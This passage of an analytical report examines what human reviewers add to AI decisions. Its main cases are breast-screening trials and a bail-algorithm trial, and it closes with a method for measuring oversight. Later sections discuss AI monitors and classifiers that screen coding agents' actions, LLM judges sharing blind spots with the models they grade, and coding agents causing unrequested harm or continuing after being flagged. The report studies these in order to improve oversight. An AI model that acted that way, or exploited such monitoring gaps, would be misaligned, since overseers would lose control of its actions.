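The trial also met its non-inferiority margin of 1.20 more narrowly than a ratio of 0.88 suggests. Recalculating the confidence interval from the counts shows that two more interval cancers in the AI-supported group would have pushed the upper limit above the margin. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority despite identical results. With equal results, showing non-inferiority would have required about 230 interval cancers in each group, which at the Swedish rate means about 130,000 women per group.

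Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. The difference is encouraging, but its confidence interval ranges from about 51% fewer to 8% more.

### Where the extra cancers came from

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, which then had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screen, later or never, or must reflect a chance difference between the groups.

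Overdiagnosis may account for part of the rise in sensitivity. Gommers and colleagues' figures match a calculation that divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. An overdiagnosed cancer adds one to both numbers, so it also raises sensitivity, as a useful detection does. If we count only the 11 extra cancers that the drop in interval cancers can account for, sensitivity rises from 73.8% to about 77%.

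Sensitivity does not reflect the difference in how many in situ cancers were found. Screening found 68 in the AI-supported group and 45 in the other, but Allegretto reports almost the same sensitivity for both, 90.7% and 91.8%.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the additional cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosed invasive cancers would fit that description too, though. In Hernström and colleagues, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were in the lowest grade, which is consistent with overdiagnosis. But 21 of the 53 were of the more aggressive subtypes, and more than half of the additional DCIS was high grade and none of it low grade, which is more consistent with benefit.

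The next screening round should help settle the matter, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round.

### What the trial cannot separate

MASAI changed several things at once. It removed the second reader for about 92% of women. Radiologists also saw the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas, and were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1%. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very unlikely should raise fewer false alarms, and those who know it is likely should miss fewer tumours. This deliberately uses the effect of rarity seen in the reader experiments.

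The 76 additional cancers are the net result of adding AI support and removing second readers. If removing second readers lost 5 cancers, the AI support gained 81, and if it lost 25, the support gained 101. The main results are consistent with either possibility, so they don't show that the second reader contributed nothing. They also don't show what the remaining radiologist contributed, because no group had the AI alone.

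The trial's data can separate some of these effects. Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the same AI on the mammograms from the group whose scans were read by two radiologists. The AI's score depends only on the image, so women with the same score should be comparable across the two groups.

| AI score | AI-supported group | Other group | What a difference would reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
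| 1–7 | One reader, who sees the score | Two readers | Removing a reader and showing the score |
| 8–9 | One reader, with score and marks | Two readers | Removing a reader, the score and the marks |
| 10 | Two readers, with score and marks | Two readers | AI support alone, including the recall instruction |

The bottom row isolates the effect of AI support, at least for suspicious mammograms. The top row comes closest to measuring the effect of removing a reader, but it combines that effect with the effect of telling the remaining radiologist that the mammogram looks normal. Separating the two would require another group in which a single radiologist reads without seeing the score. However, de Vries and colleagues note that a randomised trial can usually test only one or two arrangements, whereas they simulated most of the 17 they studied in Aberdeen.

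Radiologists' use of the AI may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference of about 20%. Combined with the final totals, these figures imply that detection was roughly 60% higher with AI among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the change, because so few cancers were found in the last part of the trial.

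All of this evidence comes from one country, one AI and one make of mammography machine, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* points out. Swedish radiologists also recall few women for further tests, so the same screening method might have a different effect on false positives elsewhere.

### AITIC: no human reader for low scores

A Spanish study, AITIC, provides some of the missing information about low-scoring mammograms, because it used the same version of Transpara and the same cut-off of 7. Its researchers call it a trial, but they did not randomise women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired design, in which a screening unit in Córdoba put the images of 31,301 women through two workflows. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, nobody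 read the 19,917 examinations that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

The AI workflow found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard workflow, and used 64% fewer readings. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, well beyond the researchers' limit of a 5% relative increase. But the extra recalls amount to between six and seven false positives per additional cancer, about the same as the Dutch programme accepted for its second reader. A service could reasonably prefer the AI workflow even though it exceeded the recall limit.

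The standard workflow found 24 cancers that the AI workflow missed. The AI had scored 11 of these at 7 or below, so no radiologist in the AI workflow saw them. Two radiologists read the other 13 with AI support but did not recall the women, so more than half of these misses were in examinations that radiologists had read.

Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in women examined by tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast. With ordinary mammography, the kind used in MASAI, two radiologists found only 2 cancers among roughly 10,800 low-scoring examinations. This suggests that removing the second reader from low-scoring mammograms in Sweden led to very few missed cancers. The finding does not apply to examinations scored 8 or 9, which also had only one reader in Sweden but had two in Spain.

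### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms, so the study tested adding AI support without removing a reader. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

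The safety net accounts for much of this. It alerted radiologists only after they had passed a mammogram. In the AI-supported group, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to the detection of 204 cancers, or 12% of all the cancers found in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. For more than half of the women in this group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other may have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Even if all 204 would have been missed, they add only 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly less than the estimated gain of 1.0. The rest of the gain could come from chance, closer attention to mammograms without a "normal" tag, or differences between the groups that the adjustment did not remove.

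#### How much depends on the adjustment

Radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI software and could see its "normal" tags in the worklist before deciding. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult cases. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI-supported group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

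Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and changed their analysis. The new analysis gives the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI, given the radiologists involved and whether the mammogram was tagged normal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI support | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
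| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a large rise in recalls into a small fall. Some correction was clearly necessary, and the researchers chose their method by testing several on simulated data. They also ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval around that figure ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

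Among mammograms without a normal tag, the published counts show that 3.7% in the AI-supported group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the other group. This imbalance is another reason for caution, and adjusting for the tag alone would not remove it. The adjustment for individual radiologists may have removed it if it arose because some sites used the AI more than others.

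In situ cancers account for about 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers detected per 1,000 in PRAIM, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the additional detections prevented any.

#### What people found among the AI's "normal" mammograms

PRAIM also provides an estimate of what human readers add on the mammograms that the AI is most confident are normal. In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them, or about 95 recalls per cancer. That is twice as many as for the first radiologist added to the AI in Stockholm. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

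Radiologists who worked without the AI software did better on mammograms that it classified as normal. They found 25 cancers in 107,164 such mammograms, with 46 recalls for each cancer found. At the same detection rate, the AI-supported group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

Radiologists in the AI-supported group recalled a slightly larger share of these women, 1.2% against 1.1%. This is some evidence against the obvious explanation for the difference in detection, deference to the tag, which we would expect to reduce recalls. The difference in detection is also only just beyond what chance would usually produce, and the radiologists' choice of software may have affected it. It is still a reason not to assume that people who see an AI's "normal" verdict will catch as many of its misses as people who don't.

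### Denmark before and after AI

The capital region of Denmark introduced AI for everyone at once, in November 2021, so radiologists could not choose which mammograms to read with it. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the year before with 58,246 screened in the year after. After the change, one senior radiologist read each mammogram that the AI scored as probably normal, and two radiologists with AI support read each of the others.

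| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positive rate | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |

The number of readings fell by a third. On these figures, the new system was better in every respect, but the women screened with AI had gone longer since their previous screen, a median of 993 days compared with 845 before AI. That gave tumours nearly five more months to appear and grow. The gap was 17.5% longer, and detection was 18% higher. Detection need not rise in exact proportion to the gap, but the delay could explain much of the increase.

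A longer gap less easily explains why false positives fell by a third. The AI's low scores may have reassured radiologists, or having fewer readers may have led to fewer false alarms. Leaving the low-scoring mammograms to senior staff could also have helped. In May 2022, the region also raised the highest score that needed only one reader, from 5 to 7, so "with AI" covers two different systems.

A longer evaluation, covering nearly three years of use, again found that more cancers were detected and radiologists had less work, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. The longer period makes chance a less likely explanation, but because this was a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could also have affected the results.

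### EDITH

The British trial EDITH will randomise women between double reading and two AI workflows. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to begin testing in April 2025. However, Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that the University of Cambridge announced the first site, in Cambridgeshire, only on 23 November 2026.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes the design. About 30 centres will enrol 660,000 women, and all women who attend a centre on the same day will be assigned to the same workflow. In the first AI workflow, the AI replaces the second reader. In the second AI workflow, which resembles MASAI, one person reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, and mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration. People settle disagreements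 in both workflows.

Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and will run all three workflows with it. This should show whether the results depend on the product, which MASAI could not show. The trial will also compare two of the workflows with the same standard. In the first, the AI takes over the second reader's role for everyone, so the trial will measure the effect of replacing that reader fairly directly. But it has no group with a single reader and no AI, and none with the AI alone, so it will not measure what the remaining human reader adds.

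The researchers will look for a gain of at least 1 detected cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to 2 additional recalls per 1,000. They will include women whose mammograms the AI cannot read, and two humans will read those mammograms as usual. The results will therefore describe a whole service, unlike those from Aberdeen, which left such women out.

EDITH should also measure interval cancers more precisely. At the Swedish rate, each group would have nearly 390 interval cancers, and equal numbers in the groups would rule out an increase of more than about 15%, ignoring the small loss of precision from assigning whole days. The numbers should be higher than this, because British screens are three years apart. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and the final analysis requires three years of follow-up or a second screen for every woman, so interval cancer results are unlikely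 before the end of 2031.

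## What is known about human review of AI decisions outside screening

EDITH will not measure what the last human reader adds, and studies of other kinds of work seldom do. Very few compare the outcomes of decisions made by a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The most informative of these studies took place in a criminal court.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a promise to return or must first deposit money (cash bail). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied what happened when the judge had advice from an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. This fixed formula, much simpler than current AI, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a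 violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail.

The algorithm made a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in about half, chosen at random. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial (counts from an earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
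|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, algorithm recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set bail, algorithm recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and algorithm both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge towards the algorithm by 5.6 percentage points. That doesn't tell us whether the decisions got better.

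#### The selective labels problem

We would like to count the judge's mistakes with and without the recommendation, but we can see only one kind. The court finds out when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime. When the judge sets bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

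Screening has the reverse problem, because a pass leaves it unknown whether the woman has cancer, whereas in court it is setting bail, the equivalent of a flag, that leaves it unknown what the defendant would have done otherwise.

Randomising what the judge sees gets around this for one comparison. Here is an invented example with 1,000 arrested people in each group.

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
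|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a new crime | 180 | 165 |
| Released, no new crime | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Chance decided who went into which group, so the number of people who would commit no crime if released should be about the same in both. Call that number *N*. The judge set bail unnecessarily for *N* − 570 people without the recommendation and *N* − 575 with it. We don't know *N*, but it disappears when we subtract, leaving 5 fewer unnecessary bails. There were also 15 fewer wrongful releases, so the recommendation prevented 20 errors per 1,000 people. In general:

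*change in unnecessary bails = − change in correct releases*

The unknown number of joint misses drops out of the relative true positive fraction in much the same way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also let the two kinds of error carry different weights, as the marginal value formula does. Their weight is the harm of an unnecessary bail divided by the harm of a wrongful release, which plays the role of *w*:

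*change in total harm = change in wrongful releases − w × change in correct releases*

The method requires that the recommendation affect people only through the judge's decision. This condition could fail if a judge told someone that the computer had rated them dangerous and that changed how the person behaved. The recommendation in one case also must not influence the judge in the next, and the researchers used only first arrests to make that more plausible.

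#### What the trial can say about the algorithm alone

The algorithm never decided alone whether someone in the trial was released or faced bail, so its error rate cannot be estimated in the same way. But the error rate can be bounded, because the outcome is known for everyone the judge released, including people for whom the algorithm recommended bail.

In the group where the judge worked without the recommendation, the judge and the algorithm disagreed about 284 people. The judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended bail. If a quarter of them (49) committed a new crime, the rate in the whole sample, the algorithm would have been wrong about the other 146. The judge set bail for the other 89, for whom the algorithm recommended release, so nobody knows which decision was right.

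- If all 89 would have committed a crime, the algorithm made 235 errors in these disagreements and the judge made 49.
- If none of them would have, the algorithm made 146 errors and the judge made 138.

On these assumptions, the algorithm's error rate is between 1 and 20 percentage points higher than the judge's. The width of that range is twice the share of cases with a hidden outcome, which is 89 of 943 here. Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range to about 15 points or less, because a judge who saw the algorithm's recommendations overruled only 70 recommendations of release.

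The range shrinks as the human and the AI agree more. With 97% agreement, it would be at most 6 points wide when both kinds of error count equally. A range that wide would be useful in a bail court, where a quarter of people commit a new crime, but nearly useless in a service where real problems make up less than 1% of cases.

#### What the trial found

The recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, though the judge followed the algorithm a little more often. Wrongful releases, unnecessary bails and total errors all stayed about the same, both in the whole sample and among men, women, white people and non-white people separately.

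The algorithm alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. Differences in wrongful releases were generally too small to distinguish from chance. So if we treat the algorithm as the first opinion and the judge as the reviewer, the judge contributed mainly by clearing false alarms, as the arbiters in Stockholm did.

Whether that makes the judge better overall depends on *w*. For new crimes, the judge working alone was clearly better only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. The earlier version of the paper puts the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The violent crime threshold is low partly because only 5% of people had a new violent crime recorded, so nearly every bail counts as unnecessary by that standard and the harsher system makes many errors.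 Below these thresholds, the data don't establish which is better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight from 1/100 to 100.

According to the abstract, replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". This is slightly too strong for new crimes, where the comparison is inconclusive if both types of error count equally.

The same data can test any AI that can make a recommendation for each case, even one that wasn't in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and found that it too would have set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and received only the facts the algorithm uses, so this is weak evidence about what a current model with the full case file would do.

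They also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the recommendation. The best rule showed it only for people with fairly high scores on the other two risks and a warning for violence, which reduced errors by 1 percentage point. A similar rule for when to follow the algorithm outright gained 0.4 points in the worst case.

The researchers present all this as an illustration of the method because the data are incomplete. They also define a correct decision narrowly, based only on what the person would do if released. Bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would commit a crime, even if the bail does not prevent it.

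### Better than the human, worse than the AI

In court, the human was probably the better decision-maker, but when the AI is better, adding a human often makes performance worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, a difference that MIT Sloan reports as statistically significant. Combinations were most promising where humans outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

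This doesn't contradict the many studies in which AI helps people. An invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions shows how both can be true.

| Who is right without help | Questions | Right after the person sees the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 480 | 480 |
| Only the AI | 270 | 180 |
| Only the person | 120 | 40 |
| Neither | 130 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **700** |

The person alone gets 600 of 1,000 cases right, and the AI alone gets 750. When they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer two-thirds of the time, but is no more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Together they get 700 right. A study comparing people with and without AI would find a gain of 10 percentage points, but an employer who kept the person to check the AI would lose 5 points compared with using the AI alone.

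A person advised by the AI does better than the person alone if most of their switches to the AI's answer are correct, and here 180 of 260 are. They do better than the AI alone only if most of their refusals to switch are correct, and here only 40 of 130 are. People who are worse at the task than the AI will usually find it hard to tell which of its answers to reject. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives an example from the meta-analysis, in which an AI detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy and the result was worse when people made the final decision. In Shi and colleagues' more recent data, always accepting the human verdict would also have lowered accuracy.

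The average in the meta-analysis is a poor forecast for any particular job. According to The Living Library, the search covered studies from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AIs were far weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, a human with the final say should lower accuracy at more of them. On the other hand, comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, and a manager may not know in advance which one is better. Overall accuracy can also understate a reviewer's value if the few errors they catch are the serious ones.

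### Approving what an AI agent proposes

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on a developer's computer, often ask for permission before they act. Answering these requests is probably one of the most common forms of human review of AI today. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for larger pieces of work.

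The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a perfectly attentive user would approve too. Agreement rates have the same weakness. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, and they may well do so.

The figure for plans shows that users do object to some things, but it is not a benchmark for permission prompts, since a user can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

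The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

#### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure whether people reject dangerous commands, which cannot be determined from the approval rate. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier, judged the same commands. The design resembles the hospital study in which Evans and colleagues slipped known cancers into radiologists' normal work.

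Anthropic gives the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

| | AI blocked | AI allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI caught 89%. If either could block a command, adding a person to the AI would raise the number caught from 937 to 943, a relative true positive fraction of 1.006. Adding the AI to a person would raise the number caught from 143 to 943.

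Even 13.6% overstates what the people would add to the AI. They caught 15% of the commands the AI blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the AI missed seem to have been harder for people too. If the people's errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of the AI's 116 misses instead of 6.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Mammogram readers in England showed no such decline in long sessions. The readers were specialists doing their main job, while the testers were trying to get something else done when the prompts interrupted them.

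Developers protecting their own systems might be more careful than paid testers with nothing to lose, or less careful, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A company testing its own product also has an interest in the result, so it would be good for another group to repeat the experiment.

The larger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report false alarms, meaning how often the testers or the AI blocked safe commands in the experiment, so only half of the marginal value formula can be filled in. The missing half matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. At one customer, Gusto, the AI blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were mistaken.

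Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and many users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

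In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. People now see a request mainly when the check has blocked the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the testers was responsible for a live system.

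### When the reviewer is another language model

When an AI check replaces a human one, the checker may make the same errors as the AI it checks. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were planted, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier catches the coding agent's own mistakes. If the agent and the classifier have the same blind spots, those are the mistakes the classifier is most likely to miss.

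*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looked for this problem in an earlier generation of language models, used as judges of other models' answers. The researchers measured how far each judge's mistakes overlapped with those of the model it was grading, then compared that overlap with the grades. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, graded 38 models on about 8,700 answers each. Judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy.

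So part of a good grade can come from the judge's resemblance to the model it grades. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer has little basis for marking it wrong, so when both make the same error, the judge appears to confirm the answer. A company therefore can't choose a judge on accuracy alone, just as it can't choose a human reviewer that way.

Using a judge from another developer may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, since Shi and colleagues found that models from two companies made many of the same errors. Human errors were less correlated with the AI's, which supports human review. But human review isn't sufficient, because people who approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, will miss most of the AI's errors even if their own judgement differs from the AI's.

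### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon make human oversight compulsory for many AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

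- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

The article does not require anyone to measure whether oversight changes decisions or improves them. A system could meet every item on the list even if its reviewer never caught an error.

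For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police, migration, border or asylum authorities when this requirement would be disproportionate. This is a kind of double reading, but the rule is stricter than in screening because both people must agree. The second person can remove false matches but can also reject true ones, and neither can find a person whom the system failed to match.

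*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as education and criminal justice. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which should include much of the software that reads mammograms. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

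Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to keep people "aware" of automation bias is weak. Providers may treat it as a duty to include a warning, and they control only some of the causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system controls others, such as workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the duty as requiring measures that reduce the bias. They also point out that providers might go too far and encourage reviewers to reject correct outputs, which would have its own drawbacks.

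Enforcement would be difficult even under their interpretation. To show that a reviewer relied too much on an AI, an authority has to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody knows it. The authority would also need more than one decision to establish a bias.

In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover only which systems count as high-risk, the European Commission promises separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. These could still recommend that organisations measure what their reviewers contribute, but they would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "effectively" means.

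## How to run a comparable study of human oversight of AI

Article 14 lets organisations employ reviewers without measuring what those reviewers contribute. Organisations could measure it using methods from breast screening. No published study of AI oversight appears to combine all the steps below, so the claim that they would work together outside screening is an inference.

1. Define the error that matters, and describe what would happen to each case without the reviewer.
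2. Have the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the AI's, on every case or on a random share of them.
3. Send every disagreement to arbiters who cannot tell which verdict came from the AI.
4. Establish the truth for every disagreement and for a random sample of agreements.
5. Count the AI errors that the reviewer corrects separately from the correct AI decisions that the reviewer overturns.
6. Where it is safe, switch the review on and off at random.
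7. Keep following the cases, because some errors come to light only later.

### Defining the error and the baseline

The definition of an error has to be narrow enough that two people who investigate the same case will usually agree on whether one occurred. For an AI that approves insurance claims, "approved a claim that the policy does not cover" is narrow enough, but "made a poor decision" is too vague.

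The baseline is usually the AI plus whatever automatic checks would remain without the reviewer. At AI companies, those checks carry out most of the oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives figures for Anthropic's internal AI agents. Each week, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work, and people review about 50. Researchers could measure how well people judge those 50 transcripts, or how much harm the monitors and people stop together, and the results could be very different. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, also stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

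The definition also needs a time limit, because an AI agent may have done the damage before anyone overrules it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Screening studies don't need such a limit, because the programme does nothing further to the woman until the readers have finished.

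### Recording and settling the verdicts

The Aberdeen study is a good model for the second step because de Vries and colleagues released the AI's result only after the routine human decision. An office that wants its reviewers to see the AI's answer could still withhold it until after they decide in a random tenth of cases. Comparing those cases with the rest would show how much the AI's answer changes the reviewers' verdicts.

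*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes the share of verdicts recorded in advance as one indicator of effective oversight. The Milan experiment showed that people can still abandon a verdict after recording it, so the log should keep both the first verdict and the final one.

Blinding the arbiters to which verdict is the AI's would keep distrust of the AI from influencing them, as it may have in Stockholm. The two verdicts should look alike, as in Strasbourg, so written decisions could appear in the same format and in random order. Any attached reasons may still reveal which decision is the AI's, so it might be necessary to leave them out.

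The people who establish the truth should not be the arbiters, because then every arbitration would be correct by definition. They also need more information than the reviewer had, such as from a phone call to the claimant or a full log of what an agent did. In screening, the biopsy provides that information.

De Vries and colleagues also specified all 17 workflows in advance and analysed the data in a secure workspace, to keep the analysis independent of the company that sold the AI. Both precautions would be easy to copy. They could not hide the study from the readers, though, and they suspect that knowing about it may have improved routine reading. Reviewers in a study of AI oversight may also try harder than usual if they know they are being measured.

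### What 98% agreement can hide

Suppose an AI approves 100,000 insurance claims. A reviewer judges the same claims, mixed with others that the AI refused, without seeing the AI's decisions. Of the 100,000 claims, the reviewer approves 98,000 and refuses 2,000. Investigators look into all 2,000 disagreements and find that the AI was wrong about 300. They also investigate a random 2,000 of the 98,000 claims that both approved, and find 14 that should have been refused.

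Fourteen in 2,000 is 0.7%, which implies about 686 joint misses among the 98,000.

| | Both approve | AI approves, reviewer would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim not covered** | about 686 | 300 |
| **Valid claim** | about 97,314 | 1,700 |
| **Total** | 98,000 | 2,000 |

*share of AI errors caught = 300 / (300 + 686) = 30%*

The estimate of joint misses depends on only 14 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from 375 to 1,151, and the share of errors caught could be anywhere from 21% to 44%. Even at 44%, a reviewer who agrees with the AI 98% of the time misses more than half of its errors.

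*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong, arguing that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not really reviewing. The AI is wrong about 1% of the claims it approves and this reviewer objects to 2% of them, so the reviewer would easily pass such a test even though 85% of those objections are mistaken.

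Each of the 1,700 mistaken objections could become a harmful override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those oversight has to reduce. If the reviewer's decision is final, the insurer refuses 1,700 valid claims to stop 300 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if wrongly refusing a claim is less than about a sixth as bad as wrongly paying one. If arbiters uphold 90% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, the insurer stops 270 bad claims and refuses 170 valid ones.

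The insurer can then work out how much staff time each correction takes. If a review takes two minutes and an arbitration ten, the total is about 3,700 hours, or nearly 14 hours for each bad claim stopped. The claims that the AI refuses need a separate calculation of the same kind, because there the reviewer helps by approving valid claims that the AI wrongly refused.

### How many agreed cases to check

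Checking more agreed claims only slowly narrows the interval for the share of errors caught. If the investigators checked 8,000 agreed claims instead of 2,000 and found 56 errors, the interval would still run from 25% to 37%.

A bigger difficulty is that rarer errors require a larger sample. In the table, the number of agreed claims stays at 98,000 and only the number of errors among them changes.

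| Errors among agreed claims | Frequency | Checks needed to expect 14 errors | Chance that 2,000 checks find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686 | 1 in 143 | 2,000 | almost zero |
| 98 | 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 | 13% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | impossible, as there are only 10 | 81% |

If each investigation takes half an hour, 2,000 of them take 1,000 hours and 14,000 take 7,000 hours, about twice as long as the reviewing itself. Even if the reviewer had caught 30 errors and a check of 2,000 agreed claims found none, there could still be almost 150 errors that both the AI and the reviewer missed. The reviewer might therefore have caught anywhere from 17% to all of the AI's errors.

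Investigators can learn more from each check by sampling suspicious cases more heavily, as in screening. But below a certain error rate, most organisations will still be unable to estimate how many errors the human and the AI both miss, and they should say so instead of reporting the agreement rate.

### Switching the review on and off

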